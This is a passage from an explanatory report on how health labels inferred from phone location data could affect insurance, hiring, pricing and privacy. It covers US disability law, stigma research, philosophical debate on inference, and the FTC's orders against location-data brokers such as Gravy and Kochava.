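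But adverse selection depends on applicants knowing something the insurer doesn't, and someone with a false label has no such knowledge. Insurers can ask about known illnesses on the application form, and an applicant who lies risks losing the payout. A location-based label would therefore mainly add information about people who conceal an illness or don't know they have one.

The label would also have to predict insurance claims. Marks (2020), in *Emergent Medical Data*, found little evidence that profiling people's health from everyday data works, even for the public health problems its supporters want to solve. But an insurer could still profit from a weak label, even if it were wrong about most people.

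Other critics object even to accurate pricing, because a person can't choose to stop having kidney disease the way a driver can learn to brake more gently. The ACA reflects this view for health insurance by spreading the cost of illness across all customers. Whether life and disability insurance should work the same way depends partly on how essential they are. US lenders don't usually require life insurance for a mortgage, but someone who loses their income and has no disability cover can lose their home.

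### How a label could reach an employer

An employer could use a health label before anyone applies, to keep a job advertisement from people in a particular audience segment. A recruitment service could add a broker's data to the score it gives each candidate. After hiring, an employer could draw its own conclusions about workers' health from a timekeeping app that records location. A manager who saw that Ruth spent three mornings a week at a dialysis clinic might give her fewer shifts. These uses are possible, but there appears to be no confirmed case of any of them with a location-based health label.

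Health data can also be collected through wellness programmes, which often reward employees for sharing steps, exercise or medical information. Employers can generally offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of health cover for meeting health targets, or up to 50% for targets related to tobacco. Under US disability law, a programme that includes medical questions must be voluntary, and the employer should normally see only group totals.

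Companies have already predicted employees' health from other data. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that Castlight Health used insurance claims and searches in its health app to identify women who might be planning a pregnancy. Castlight sent them relevant advice and told employers only how many there were. But in a small firm, group totals may reveal almost as much as names. If Ruth worked in an office of five people, a report that one employee had kidney disease would probably lead her coworkers to guess who it was.

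### What disability law covers

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers with at least 15 employees from asking applicants whether they have a disability before making a job offer. An employer could seemingly get around this rule by buying a health label from a broker. A court might treat the purchase as a prohibited inquiry, but this appears to be untested.

The ADA also protects people who are "regarded as" disabled. Applicants must show that the employer acted because of a real or perceived impairment. Since 2008, they have not had to show that they have the impairment or that the employer thought it limited their lives. If an employer rejected Ruth because a data file listed kidney disease, she could sue even though her kidneys are healthy.

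If the employer instead learned that she takes her father to dialysis and rejected her because it expected her to need time off, another part of the ADA would apply. It prohibits discrimination against people because of their relationship with a disabled person.

There are gaps in this protection:

- It doesn't cover being regarded as having a minor condition that should last six months or less, so a label such as "flu" wouldn't count.
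- People who are only regarded as disabled have no right to adjustments such as different hours.
- It may not cover predictions. In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe* (2019), a railway refused to hire a man with severe obesity because it feared he would develop conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. A federal appeals court ruled that the ADA didn't protect him from discrimination over a condition he didn't yet have.

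The last gap could matter a great deal for models that estimate future illness. An employer probably breaks the law by rejecting someone labelled "has diabetes", but may not by rejecting someone labelled "likely to develop diabetes". The label "unhealthy" is also hard to challenge, because it doesn't name an impairment.

### Patchy protection for weight

People labeled "overweight" have much less legal protection than people labeled as having "kidney disease". Several federal appeals courts have ruled that obesity counts as an impairment under the ADA only if an underlying physical disorder causes it. Someone who is heavy without such a disorder, or whom a model wrongly labels as heavy, usually has no federal claim.

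A few states and cities go further. Michigan has banned weight discrimination at work since the 1970s, and New York City has done so since 2023. Washington State's highest court ruled in 2019 that obesity always counts as an impairment under the state's disability law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that obesity can be a disability if it limits someone's working life over the long term, a test that a person only a pound over the BMI threshold would rarely meet.

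So the same false label can be unlawful in Detroit and lawful across the state line in Ohio. An employer that recruits nationally might find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere, but has little reason to if applicants can't detect the label.

### Why applicants seldom find out

US employers that use a report from a consumer reporting agency need the applicant's written permission, and they must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. These rules can expose mistakes, but they apply only if the data supplier counts as a consumer reporting agency. Many data brokers say they aren't, and their contracts often forbid customers from using the data for hiring or insurance decisions. A customer who breaks the contract is unlikely to tell the applicant.

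An applicant may learn only that the employer chose another candidate, which also happens to most applicants without a label. To show discrimination, they would need to find the label in the employer's system and connect it to the decision. A person who never sees the job advertisement has even less evidence, because they receive no rejection.

Drivers are slightly better off than job applicants. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office directs drivers to LexisNexis and Verisk, where they can request their own reports. Job applicants have no equivalent place to check every health label a recruiter might have bought.

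### What hiring experiments show

Researchers can measure discrimination by sending employers fictional applications that differ in one detail. In *Obesity, Attractiveness, and Differential Treatment in Hiring* (2009), the economist Dan-Olof Rooth sent pairs of applications to Swedish employers, each with a photograph of the applicant's face. Rooth had edited one photograph in each pair to make the applicant look obese. The edited photographs lowered the rate of interview invitations by six percentage points for men and eight for women.

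For men, the difference seemed to result mainly from employers finding the edited faces less attractive, while for women it seemed to come from weight itself. The label "obese" in a data file doesn't show a face, so it might affect men less than the photographs did.

Depression and other mental illnesses also reduce job applicants' chances. In *The stigma of mental illness in the labor market*, Hipes, Lucas and colleagues (2016) compared responses to 635 applications for US jobs, some mentioning a past mental illness and others a past physical injury. Employers called back fewer of the applicants who had been mentally ill. Because both groups had a medical history, a general reluctance to hire people who have been unwell can't explain the difference.

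A Belgian experiment suggests that part of the hiring penalty for depression can come from the gap in employment. *First depressed, then discriminated against?* (Baert, De Visschere and colleagues, 2016) found that applicants who had spent a year out of work with depression were about a third less likely to get an interview than applicants with a job. But this penalty wasn't clearly larger than the one for an unexplained year out of work.

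In all three experiments, the employer saw the information in the application. Employers might trust a purchased label less or ignore it. But software that ranks candidates could use the label without anyone seeing it, and applicants would lose the choice of whether to disclose an illness.

### Proxy discrimination: a worked example

An employer can disadvantage disabled people without having any health labels. Suppose a company wants to avoid hiring people who are often absent. Its software has no data on disability, but it flags applicants whose phones visit few places. The company has 1,000 applicants, and these invented figures show how many would often be absent if it hired them:

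| | Flagged | Often absent | Not flagged | Often absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 disabled applicants | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| 800 other applicants | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 180 | 24 (13%) | 820 | 56 (7%) |

Flagged applicants are about twice as likely to be absent as the rest, but only because the flag is a proxy, or substitute, for disability. Disabled applicants are more likely to be flagged. Among disabled applicants, those with the flag are no more likely to be absent than those without it, and the same is true among non-disabled applicants.

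If the company rejects everyone with the flag, it turns away 50% of disabled applicants and 10% of the others, including 156 people who would rarely have been absent. Removing the flag might not solve the problem, because the software could use another proxy, such as short walking distances or regular trips to a medical district.

The ADA restricts hiring criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are relevant to the job and necessary for the business, but someone has to notice the pattern before the law can help. The pattern is obvious in the table because it separates disabled applicants from the others, but an employer that obeys the ban on asking about disability usually won't have the data to make that comparison. An outside auditor could collect the data separately and give the employer only the results.

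This proxy would be more defensible if people who visited few places were absent more often within both groups, because the flag would then contain some real information about attendance. The employer would still have to explain why it needed to track applicants' phones instead of asking their previous employers for references.

### Personalised prices

Shops and app companies can use health labels to estimate how much a customer would pay. Illness can make people willing to pay more because they need something urgently or can't easily go elsewhere. In August 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy for personalised pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set a price based on what it thinks an individual will spend.

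The FTC gives seven examples of practices that could break the law if companies don't disclose them properly. Two are closely related to health:

- A ride-hailing company charges someone more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggest a life-threatening emergency or condition.
- A food delivery company charges someone more because data suggest that they are unlikely or unable to leave home.

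A delivery company could apply the second practice using only data on how long a customer stays at home. After Ruth spends a weekend decorating her home, the app might treat her as housebound and raise the price of her Monday dinner. The examples are hypothetical, and the FTC doesn't accuse any company of either practice. It acknowledges that nobody knows how widely businesses personalise prices.

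The FTC can't ban personalised pricing. It argues that where people expect everyone to see the same price, a company should disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and what kinds of data were used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. A company that hides this information could be acting deceptively or unfairly under existing consumer law. The FTC takes no position on whether personalised prices can be unfair even when fully disclosed.

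The public could comment on the proposed policy until 25 September 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. Even in final form, it would not bind companies or courts, and the FTC would have to prove a violation of existing law in each case.

If the delivery app disclosed to Ruth that it had raised her price because her phone seldom left home, she could order from someone else or cook. But a person who really can't leave home may have to accept the price even after reading the notice. The FTC also suggests private browsing or a virtual private network, which hides a computer's internet address. Neither would stop an app from reading her location once she had given it permission.

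Personalised pricing doesn't harm every customer. Suppose 100 people want a delivery from a company that has no costs and can perfectly identify which of them are housebound. The housebound customers would pay up to $12 and the others up to $5.

| | One price for everyone | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 housebound, 80 others | $5, everyone buys, revenue $500 | $12 and $5, everyone buys, revenue $640 |
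| 50 housebound, 50 others | $12, only the housebound buy, revenue $600 | $12 and $5, everyone buys, revenue $850 |

In the first case, each housebound customer pays $7 more under personalised pricing, and only the company benefits. In the second, personalised pricing lets 50 other people buy a delivery they would otherwise have gone without. The housebound customers don't pay less in either case, though a competitor could change this by offering them a delivery for $11. The FTC concludes from the limited research that personalised pricing probably raises profits and helps some customers at the expense of others, and that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

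New York and New Jersey have already passed laws aimed at personalised pricing, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New York requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

The retailer Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which San Diego County's district attorney accused it of using customers' locations to set prices, according to Kiowa County Press' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law*. That case didn't involve health. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a wider investigation of such pricing in January 2026, and said in May that it was unclear whether other companies had used GM's location data to predict what people would pay.

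## Privacy loss and stigma

A health label can hurt people even if no insurer, employer or shop ever uses it. Someone they know might see it and treat them differently, or they might see it themselves and start to believe it. They might also avoid places that could lead to another label.

### Exposure to family, police and the public

*Your Apps Know Where You Were Last Night, and They're Not Keeping It Secret* (2018), a New York Times investigation, examined location records from more than a million phones in the New York area. The records contained no names, but reporters identified a maths teacher because only one person travelled daily between a certain house and a certain school. The records also showed the teacher's visits to a Weight Watchers meeting and a dermatologist's office. Another phone had gone from a house outside Newark to a Planned Parenthood clinic and stayed for more than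 an hour.

The teacher let the newspaper publish these details, but other people have not had that choice. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercial app data to link a phone to a senior official of the US bishops' conference, and reported that the phone had been used for the gay dating app Grindr and taken to gay bars. The official resigned shortly before the story appeared. The case did not involve illness, but the same method would reveal visits to an addiction clinic, because someone with the data can find the phone that stays overnight at a known address and list where else it goes.

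Stalkers could also obtain location data. In 2019 a reporter for the news site Motherboard gave a bounty hunter $300 and a phone number, and got back the phone's approximate location. The data had passed from the carrier through a chain of resellers. An abusive partner who knew the same bounty hunter could have found out which clinic someone was visiting.

In other cases, software assigned the health label and passed it on, but used online posts or purchases instead of location. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) describes Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when someone "could be going through a tough time". Samaritans did not tell the people who wrote the tweets or ask for their consent. An alert might have prompted a friend to call,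 but it could also have gone to a bully or former partner who followed the person. Nine days after the launch, following a public outcry, the charity took Radar offline permanently.

According to Marks, Facebook used software to score users' posts for suicide risk, and staff who reviewed the highest scores could ask police to visit the user at home. US police can enter without a warrant if they reasonably believe someone is in danger, and the person can end up hospitalized against their will. Such alerts have saved lives, according to news reports, but Marks objects that Facebook kept the details of the system secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the predictions were wrong.

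The best-known story about a family is weaker evidence. Holder (2020) illustrates inference with the story that the retailer Target worked out from a girl's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her coupons. In the 2012 New York Times version, which relies on a store employee's memory, her father complained to the store and only later learned that the prediction was right.

### What research on stigma has found

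A label can affect people even when no one is openly hostile to them. The sociologist Bruce Link and colleagues proposed in the 1980s that people learn early in life how others regard the mentally ill. Someone who is later labeled mentally ill expects rejection, and may hide their history or withdraw from other people before anyone has rejected them.

Weight labels seem to have lasting effects. Hunger and Tomiyama (2014), in *Weight Labeling and Obesity*, followed 2,379 American girls from age 10 to 19. Girls who had been told they were "too fat" had 1.66 times the odds of being obese at 19, compared with girls who weighed the same at 10 but had not been told this. If 20% of the unlabeled girls became obese, about 29% of the labeled girls would. Relatives may have commented on girls who were already gaining weight, so the comments may not explain the whole difference.

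A health label can do harm even when it is wrong. In *Perceived Weight Status and Risk of Weight Gain Across Life in US and UK Adults* (2015), Robinson, Hunger and Daly found that people who believed they were overweight later gained more weight than people who didn't, whether or not the belief was correct. An experiment suggests that stigma is one reason. In *The Ironic Effects of Weight Stigma* (2014), Major, Hunger and colleagues gave female students a news article about discrimination against either overweight job applicants or smokers. Women who considered themselves overweight ate more of the snacks on offer if they had read the article about weight.

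*Correlates and Consequences of Internalized Stigma for People Living with Mental Illness* (Livingston and Boyd, 2010) reviewed 127 studies. People with mental illness who applied stereotypes about it to themselves tended to have less hope, lower self-esteem and more severe symptoms. Most of the studies took all their measurements at a single point in time, so severe symptoms may also have led people to think worse of themselves.

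Even a correct label that carries little stigma can change how people behave. Haynes, Sackett and colleagues (1978) screened Canadian steelworkers for high blood pressure. In *Increased Absenteeism from Work after Detection and Labeling of Hypertensive Patients*, they reported that workers who learned they had it took 80% more sick leave the following year, while absence across the workforce rose by 9%.

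In nearly all this research, the label came from a doctor, a relative or the person's own opinion. Three experiments come closer to a machine's label:

- **Targeted advertisements.** Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, showed students an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product. Students who thought an advertiser had picked it for them because of their web browsing then rated themselves as greener than other students did. This happened only when the implied label had some connection to their past behaviour.
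- **Automated depression screening.** In a German trial by Kohlmann and colleagues (2024), 1,178 people scored above the cut-off on an online depression questionnaire. The researchers randomly chose who received an automated message about the result. Six months later, the groups' depression scores did not differ significantly.
- **Random genetic results.** For *Learning One's Genetic Risk Changes Physiology Independent of Actual Genetic Risk* (2019), Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues told people at random that they had a good or a bad version of a gene linked to fitness. Those who heard bad news then did worse on a treadmill test than they had before, whichever version they really had.

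The German result is reassuring, but those participants had chosen to take a depression test and saw their results in private, whereas Ruth would learn that a company she had never heard of considered her depressed. No researchers appear to have given people health labels inferred from their location histories and measured the effects.

### Avoiding care and leaving the phone at home

Fear of exposure keeps some people from getting help. Clement, Schauman and colleagues (2015) combined 144 studies with about 90,000 participants in *What Is the Impact of Mental Health-Related Stigma on Help-Seeking?* Stigma had a small to moderate negative effect on seeking help and ranked fourth among the barriers people reported. The most common stigma-related worry was that others would find out.

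Other people see a doctor but withhold information. In a US survey that Agaku, Adisa and colleagues analysed in 2014, 12.3% of adults had withheld information from a health professional because of concerns about privacy or security. Marks cites research in which military veterans kept things from their doctors for fear that the information would be used against them. Marks predicts that automated inference will make this worse, because patients may feel that doctors can learn their secrets even if they say nothing. This prediction is about medical surveillance in general.

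Weight has similar effects. In *Exploring the Association Between Body Weight, Stigma of Obesity, and Health Care Avoidance* (2002), Drury and Louis surveyed 216 women. Some had put off appointments because they had gained weight or didn't want to step on the scales.

Evidence about phone tracking itself is much thinner. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, privacy groups advised people to consider leaving their phones at home when they went to a clinic. We can't tell from this advice how many people followed it or how many stayed away from clinics.

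People who leave their phones behind can't call for help or look up directions, and their location records may lead to a different label. In the earlier example of an ordinary week, Ruth spent 10% of her time at the clinic. If she left her phone at home during those visits, her recorded home stay would rise from 70% to 80% and her location entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. She would avoid the "kidney disease" label, but her record would look more like that of someone with depression.

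### Two surveys of attitudes to location data

Boutet and Morel gave their 99 engineering students questionnaires about location data before and after a demonstration. During the demonstration, the students explored real traces that the researchers supplied, using a platform that inferred gender, personality, home and workplace, but nothing about health.

Before the demonstration, all the students believed that location data could reveal where someone works, and 94% believed it could reveal where someone lives, which is usually just as easy to find. Ten per cent thought nobody could re-identify them from such data. Afterwards, 7% still thought so, although 84% now felt poorly protected.

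The students' fears were mostly about things other than illness. When Boutet and Morel asked how a malicious person could misuse location data, the answers included 88 mentions of surveillance, stalking, inference and other misuse of information, 51 of economic harms and 31 of physical harms. Burglary and other robbery came up 28 times and targeted advertising three times. The researchers' list of answer types has no entry for stigma or exposure of an illness. Few students may have thought of these harms, or the researchers may have counted such answers under "inference".

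The demonstration seems to have worried people more than it changed their plans. In the results section, 33 students intended to limit apps' access and delete their location history, fewer than the 47% reported in the abstract. The study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teacher wanted.

Awasthi, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"*, surveyed 1,405 US adults. Each participant read five short scenarios in which someone wanted a type of location data for a particular purpose, such as a doctor who wanted to see the participant's walking routes to monitor their wellness. A map or chart showed what the data would look like, and participants rated their comfort on a five-point scale. The researchers drew the scenarios at random from 445 combinations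 so that they could estimate the effect of each part of a scenario separately.

Who wanted the data made the biggest difference:

| Who wants the data | Odds of a higher comfort rating, compared with a company |
|---|---|
| Family | 4.09 times |
| Emergency services | 3.21 times |
| Doctor | 2.94 times |
| Academic researchers | 1.71 times |
| Federal agency, such as the FBI | 0.78 times |
| Employer | 0.53 times |

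People were much more comfortable with a doctor learning something about them than with an employer learning the same thing. They were most comfortable with family, but someone hiding a diagnosis from a controlling partner would presumably answer differently.

The kind of data had less effect. The odds of a higher comfort rating were 0.74 times as high for detailed maps of a person's most frequent trips as for a detailed map of places visited. If half of people were comfortable sharing the places, about 43% would be comfortable sharing the trips. No other detailed route data differed significantly from places visited. Awasthi and colleagues compared 17 kinds of data with places visited, so one such result could easily be chance. It is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that people are more concerned about routes than about places. The evidence that blurring helps is stronger. Showing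 only an area instead of an exact home address, or only the amount of walking instead of the routes, raised the odds to more than 1.5 times those for places visited.

On average, participants rated companies slightly above neutral. However, the scenarios described the data and the purpose, but not that a company might conclude that someone was ill. TrackingAdvisor's users, who saw the conclusions, rated health traits very sensitive more often than any other traits. Some of PRIVA-SEE's participants objected to inferences because they were correct.

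### Whether an inference can violate privacy

Advertisers can defend health labels by arguing that they already hold the location data lawfully and have only drawn inferences from it. The philosopher Mainz (2022) defends a version of this argument in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Mainz's "Inference Principle" holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

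In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he concludes that Smith's kidneys are failing. Smith didn't know about this connection and wouldn't have wanted Tom to make it. But Tom learned both facts properly and reasoned correctly, and Mainz sees no step at which Tom could have wronged Smith. Mainz adds that merely knowing or thinking something about a person does not usually violate their rights.

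Rumbold and Wilson, whose earlier paper Mainz is answering, argue that people can't give up a right by accident. For example, someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car hasn't given the car away. In their main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research, unaware that it shows she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher discovers this and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Annabel made her DNA public but kept her right to privacy over the disorder. By the same reasoning, Ruth's father could share his location with a weather app without giving up the right to keep his kidney disease private.

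Rumbold and Wilson accept an awkward consequence of this view. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and worked out her disorder from her stories, that alone would infringe her rights. Mainz takes the point further with a man who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. If his neighbour drives one and wants to keep his politics private, the man would have to look away whenever the neighbour drove home, to avoid inferring how he votes.

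That objection is much weaker against a company. People can't always stop themselves from drawing a conclusion, but a data broker has to build a model, run it and store the result, and it could choose not to. Mainz extends the principle to inferences made by computers. But the argument about private thoughts doesn't excuse the further act of selling the label to strangers.

The principle also protects only those who obtained their data legitimately. Mainz is willing to grant that companies and governments obtain much of their personal information illegitimately, and the principle does not address what they infer from that information. It would therefore be little help to a broker that lost an advertising auction but kept the coordinates it had received for Ruth.

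Marks judges an inference by whether it moves information out of the setting it belongs to, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. In Marks's example, a passenger takes an Uber to a clinic. Most people would find it out of place if the driver asked about the passenger's health. Marks argues that the company would break the same norm if it worked out the illness by combining the drop-off point with a list of the doctors in the building and the passenger's recent card purchases. It would be turning an address the passenger shared to get a ride into medical information.

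Contextual integrity explains why the same fact can be harmless at a clinic and intrusive in an advertising file. But it depends on people's expectations, which can change. Marks warns that technology companies are getting people used to constant surveillance. If everyone came to expect a taxi app to guess their illnesses, an objection based on contextual integrity would need some other grounds.

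The brokers' claim that location isn't sensitive in itself fits a single reading much better than a long record. The law professor Price argues that AI makes it difficult to identify what counts as "health data", because software can draw accurate conclusions about health from data with no obvious connection to it. A rule that protected only individual readings at hospitals would not cover a depression label inferred from hundreds of days of location data that aren't sensitive individually.

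### True labels, false labels and hidden labels

Suppose a broker correctly labels Ruth's father "kidney disease" and gives Ruth the same label by mistake. He loses control over who knows about his illness, and correcting the file can't restore that control. Ruth has no kidney disease to expose, but anyone who reads the file will believe she has it.

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth has lost any privacy. On one view, only a true belief about someone can reduce their privacy, so the wrong done to Ruth is more like defamation. Mainz also finds it strange to call a false belief a privacy violation, and limits the argument to correct inferences. A large share of health labels are wrong, including most of the depression labels in the earlier illustration, so the argument does not cover them.

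False labels often expose private information too. Ruth's file may wrongly label her as a kidney patient, but it still shows that she spends three mornings a week at a dialysis clinic. To correct the mistake, she would have to reveal that her father is ill. Someone labeled "in recovery from alcohol addiction" because of a choir could explain the mistake more easily, though not everyone would believe them.

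Ruth can't be ashamed of a label she never sees, or come to believe it, but other people may still act on it. Marks imagines a doctor whose screen shows a warning that a patient is at high risk of suicide. The warning is only a statistical prediction, but it could change how the doctor sees the patient. The patient might then get less pain relief after an operation and never learn why.

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that many worries about algorithms are really about inferences that "we cannot predict, understand, or refute". According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), private companies are less likely than public bodies to have binding decision-making procedures, which leaves people with few ways to challenge an inference they consider unfair.

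Some labels would be hard to refute even if the company showed them to everyone. "Likely depressed" is a statement about probability, so the company could insist that it was a reasonable estimate for someone with Ruth's movements, even if she was cheerful.

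## Laws on inferring health from location

Suppose a broker records Ruth's mornings at the dialysis clinic, infers that she has kidney disease and sells that inference to an insurer. A law could restrict the trade in her location data, the labelling of her as a kidney patient, or the insurer's decision. The insurance, disability and pricing rules described earlier mostly govern decisions. Privacy laws mostly govern data, and they differ in whether they also cover labels inferred from it.

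| Law | Location history | Health label | Use of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US) | Only if a healthcare provider, a health insurer or their contractor holds it | Same | Same |
| FTC Act (US) | Yes, if people didn't consent | Disputed within the FTC | Only if unfair or deceptive |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington State) | Yes, if it could indicate an attempt to get health care | Yes | Needs consent |
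| State bans on selling precise geolocation | Sale only | Varies | No |
| GDPR (EU) | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### Why HIPAA doesn't cover phone locations

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, protects information according to who holds it. It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the firms that process their bills, and contractors who handle patient data for them. The dialysis clinic must protect its record that Ruth's father arrived at 7:15 on Monday, but HIPAA doesn't require the same of a speedometer app that records the visit, because the app isn't working for the clinic or an insurer. The Gilmer Mirror, which reprinted the KFF Health News report on tracked patients, points out that the same gap exists for phones in hospitals, abortion clinics and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings.

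If a patient asks a hospital to send medical records to an app the patient chose, HIPAA generally no longer protects the copy the app holds.

US health officials once tried to apply HIPAA to a kind of health inference, telling hospitals that the law could protect a record linking someone's internet address to a visit to a public web page about a medical condition. In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024), a federal judge in Texas struck down that part of the guidance, reasoning that a visit to a page doesn't show why the person visited. A court that applied the same reasoning to location data might decide that a record of someone sitting in a clinic's waiting room reveals too little about their health for HIPAA to protect it.

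### The FTC's first four location cases

The FTC has had to rely on a general consumer law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices but doesn't mention health, location or inference. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

Four companies settled such cases in 2024 and early 2025:

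| Company | Order final | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode | April 2024 | No selling or using data about visits to sensitive places |
| InMarket | May 2024 | No selling precise location data of any kind |
| Gravy Analytics | January 2025 | No selling, disclosing or using data about visits to sensitive places |
| Mobilewalla | January 2025 | No selling data about visits to sensitive places |

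These restrictions have exceptions. For instance, the Gravy order allows some uses for national security and law enforcement (FTC, 2025). The X-Mode order also required the company to have procedures that stop recipients from linking its data to political protests or to places that serve LGBTQ+ people (FTC, 2024).

InMarket is the clearest example of a company using people's locations to give them a general label like "unhealthy". The FTC alleged that it compared location histories with places of interest to advertisers and sorted people into nearly 2,000 audience segments, including "wealthy and not healthy". The FTC didn't describe how InMarket chose people for that segment. InMarket allegedly told users of its shopping apps that their location would help them earn reward points or remember their shopping lists, but not that the company would combine it with other data for advertising.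 The FTC's order bars InMarket from selling products that categorise people by their visits to sensitive places.

The Gravy order covers existing labels most explicitly. The FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* requires Gravy to delete every "data product" it built from locations collected without consent, and defines the term to include inferences and audience segments. Gravy may keep a product if it obtains proof of consent or makes the data anonymous or non-sensitive. It must also tell customers who received such location data in the past three years about the deletion requirement. The order doesn't require Gravy to notify customers who bought only labels.

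The same order may contain a loophole, because it lets Gravy convert data about sensitive places into something that is "not Location Data". The clause was probably meant to let the company clean its files. But read literally, it might allow Gravy to turn Ruth's clinic visits into the label "kidney disease" and keep only the label, because a diagnosis isn't a location. The FTC would have good grounds to reject that reading, since its complaint against Gravy covered sensitive labels as well as the sale of coordinates.

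### Can an inference be unfair?

The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC Act covers labels. Most treated selling sensitive labels as wrong in itself. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, who issued a joint statement on Mobilewalla, objected to its segments for groups such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the settlements but rejected that charge. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, compared a broker to a private investigator who watches someone walk into a hospital. The investigator may conclude that the person is ill and sell that conclusion to a client, but may not break in or plant cameras to find out. In Ferguson's view, the law restricts how companies get data and "does not prohibit drawing whatever conclusions one wants" from data they got lawfully. Other laws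 may still forbid particular uses, such as hiring decisions based on race.

Ferguson's position is close to Mainz's argument that legitimately obtained information can be used for any inference, but it is less permissive than it sounds, because Ferguson would require consent to sell conclusions as well as the underlying data. Ruth let an app use her location to show her speed, which isn't consent to a diagnosis.

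Ferguson also argues that the FTC has no objective way to decide which characteristics are sensitive. The complaints listed attendance at political protests, which is public, but left out gun ownership, which many owners keep private. Health labels raise the same difficulty. Almost anyone would list "has kidney disease" as sensitive, but regulators could reasonably disagree about "overweight" or "interested in fitness".

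The comparison with an investigator is weaker, because an investigator has to choose a target and spend days following that person, while Gravy claimed to receive signals from about a billion phones. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records, even though officers may follow a suspect in public. That ruling limits the government and doesn't bind brokers.

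### The Kochava case

Kochava, an Idaho company that measures mobile advertising, fought the FTC for almost four years. Kochava sued the FTC in 2022 instead of negotiating, and the FTC sued Kochava in August that year. Kochava's data came from hundreds of millions of phones and could allegedly show visits to health facilities, places of worship and shelters. According to the FTC (2025), the data let others identify people and exposed them to "stigma, stalking, discrimination, job loss, and even physical violence".

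In May 2023 the judge dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava but let the agency amend it. One weakness was that buyers could only infer private facts from the coordinates, and such inferences can be wrong. The amended complaint described in much more detail what Kochava sold alongside the coordinates, including names, incomes and audience segments. It alleged that the segments drew on visits to places in categories such as "Health", according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. WilmerHale's *Federal Court Unseals FTC Complaint Against Kochava Alleging Unfair Data Practices* (2023) reports that one segment was called "Expecting Parents".

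In February 2024 the same judge let the case proceed. *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2024) found it plausible that selling vast amounts of such data was unfair, both because it deprived people of privacy and because it exposed them to further harms. Kochava objected that none of the FTC's examples of harm involved its own data. The judge replied that the law also covers practices likely to cause injury, so harm from the sale of similar data was relevant. The parties settled before trial, so no court has decided whether selling a health label is unfair in itself.

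The FTC approved the settlement 2–0 and filed it on 4 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026). Judge B. Lynn Winmill signed it on 25 June, making it a court order. For ten years, it binds Kochava and its subsidiary Collective Data Solutions, which took over the broker business. The companies neither admit nor deny the allegations, and the order imposes no fine.

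The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets these main requirements:

- The companies may not sell or disclose precise location data associated with a sensitive place, unless they deal directly with the person, have the person's express consent and use the data for a service the person asked for.
- They must check that people consented to the collection of any location data that comes from suppliers, and stop using data that fails the check.
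- By late September 2026, they had to make older data collected without consent anonymous or non-sensitive, unless they could prove consent after all.
- They must delete a person's location data within 30 days of a request, and stop using it within 30 days if the person withdraws consent.
- They must tell people who received their data, or offer a way to ask those recipients to delete it.

The last two help only people who know that Kochava exists. Ruth had never dealt with the company or seen its file, so she would have to find the company before asking about the file.

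A private class action had already led to some similar changes. In a November 2025 settlement, Kochava agreed to filter out visits to sensitive places and to limit the use of data for machine learning, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). The limit on machine learning could matter for depression models, which learn from movement and may not need data on visits to sensitive places.

### Criticism of the Kochava order

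In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the order's definition of sensitive locations the narrowest in this line of cases. It covers medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare, shelters and services for homeless people and survivors of domestic violence, and military or federal law enforcement sites. Unlike the earlier orders, it leaves out union offices, prisons, ethnic associations and services for refugees or immigrants.

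This narrowing affects health labels less than some others, because medical facilities are still covered. But the Gravy order gave examples, including psychiatric hospitals and outpatient addiction clinics, while the Kochava order uses only the words "medical facilities". A dialysis clinic surely qualifies, but a pharmacy might not, and pharmacies aren't among Gravy's examples either. An Alcoholics Anonymous meeting in a church hall would be covered because of the church, but the same meeting in a community centre might not be.

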